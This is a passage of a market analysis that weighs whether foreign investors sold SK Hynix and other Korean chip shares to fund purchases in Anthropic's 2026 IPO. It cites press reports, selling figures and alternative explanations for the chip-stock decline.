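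Korean media made the stronger claim that foreign investors were selling Samsung and SK Hynix shares to pay for Anthropic's. The broadcaster SBS reported this on 16 November, three days before Anthropic began trading, and added that SK Hynix had fallen 11.5% on the day in July when investors subscribed for CXMT's shares. Mohamed El-Erian, chief economic adviser at the insurer Allianz, argued more generally that investors must sell other holdings to make room for a listing as large as Anthropic's, according to UDN's *Anthropic成功上市 為何反而給全球AI概念股潑冷水？*.

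The figures for foreign selling are at least consistent with funds selling Korean shares to buy into Anthropic's public offering. From the start of November to the 17th, foreign investors sold a net 12.31 trillion won ($9.21 billion) of Korean shares. More than half of that, 6.68 trillion won (about $5 billion), was SK Hynix, according to a Korea Herald report summarised in UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO will test Samsung shares*. SK Hynix was an obvious share to sell because funds could raise a lot of cash from it quickly and many still had a profit on it. The SK Hynix sales could have paid for 6% of Anthropic's offering.

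However, nobody has published figures that track money moving from one share to the other. Foreign investors had also sold SK Hynix on this scale without any such listing. The Hans India's *Net foreign selling in S. Korea hits all-time high in Nov* reported that they sold a net 8.7 trillion won of its shares in November 2025. That selling was attributed to fading hope of lower US interest rates and uncertainty about AI. At the lower prices of that time, it amounted to more than twice as many shares as foreigners sold in the first half of November 2026.

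The timing also fits poorly with the idea that investors sold shares to raise cash for Anthropic's offering. Korea's main share index had been falling since early October and was down 26% by 20 November, according to an analyst quoted in The Korea Times' *Seoul stocks dip to 10-month low* (2026). Some funds may have begun saving for Anthropic that early. But SK Hynix kept falling after Anthropic listed, by 5.9% on 20 November and 11% on 25 November, when investors who had bought in the offering should no longer have needed to raise cash for it.

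Other explanations fit those days at least as well. SBS named the fear of tighter US controls on chip sales to China as the biggest cause of the fall on 20 November and mentioned Anthropic second. Takehiro Okada of Rheos Capital Works thought hedge funds had bought AI shares hoping a successful listing would lift them all, then had to sell when the shares did not rise (The Business Times' *Chip sell-off turns into stampede in Asia as AI fears grow*). US government bonds and the dollar rose at the same time, so at least some investors were moving into safer assets rather than another AI company.

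Korean retail investors bought Anthropic shares without abandoning chips. They bought $163.8 million of Anthropic on its first day of trading, slightly less than the $173.4 million of SK Hynix ADRs they had bought in July, according to IBTimes Australia's *Korean Retail Investors Bought $163.8 Million of Anthropic on Debut Day*. The next day they bought a net 1.59 trillion won of shares on the main Korean market, about seven times their first-day purchases of Anthropic.

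Shares in chip makers and Anthropic have more often moved together than in opposite directions, as they would tend to do if investors were mainly switching from chip makers to Anthropic. SK Hynix opened 7% lower on 19 August after reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing more slowly than investors had hoped, according to Kim's *앤트로픽이 오히려 AI 악재됐다*. It rose 5.2% on 27 October, which Daishin Securities attributed largely to Anthropic's strong results, according to Kim's *앤트로픽이 살린 AI 투심*. Shares in both companies sank on 25 November and recovered strongly over the following week.

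Anthropic and the chip stocks did move in opposite directions on 4 December, after the report of weak revenue at OpenAI. Anthropic rose by 4.1%, while Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD fell by around 8%, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). Investors may have reasoned that Anthropic was winning customers from OpenAI, whereas chip makers sell to both and would suffer if OpenAI had to cut its spending. That would explain the difference even if funds weren't selling chip stocks to buy Anthropic.

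The size of the losses does not support the claim either. SK Hynix lost about $150 billion of market value between 4 and 20 November, more than the $107 billion Anthropic raised in its public and private sales combined. Most of that lost value was not money moved elsewhere. When a few owners sell at a lower price, the market values everyone else's shares at that price too, although no cash has left the company or its other shareholders.

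Some funds probably did sell SK Hynix to buy Anthropic, which may have deepened the fall in the first half of November. Seo Sang-young of Mirae Asset Securities made a similar argument about American chip shares, according to Hindustan Times' *South Korean shares hit 10-month low*. He thought their losses were unlikely to continue because demand for AI had not fallen. Some of the cash should also return to the chip makers as orders. Anthropic has committed to spend about $70.7 billion within twelve months, nearly as much as its public offering raised, and most of that will go to computing capacity.
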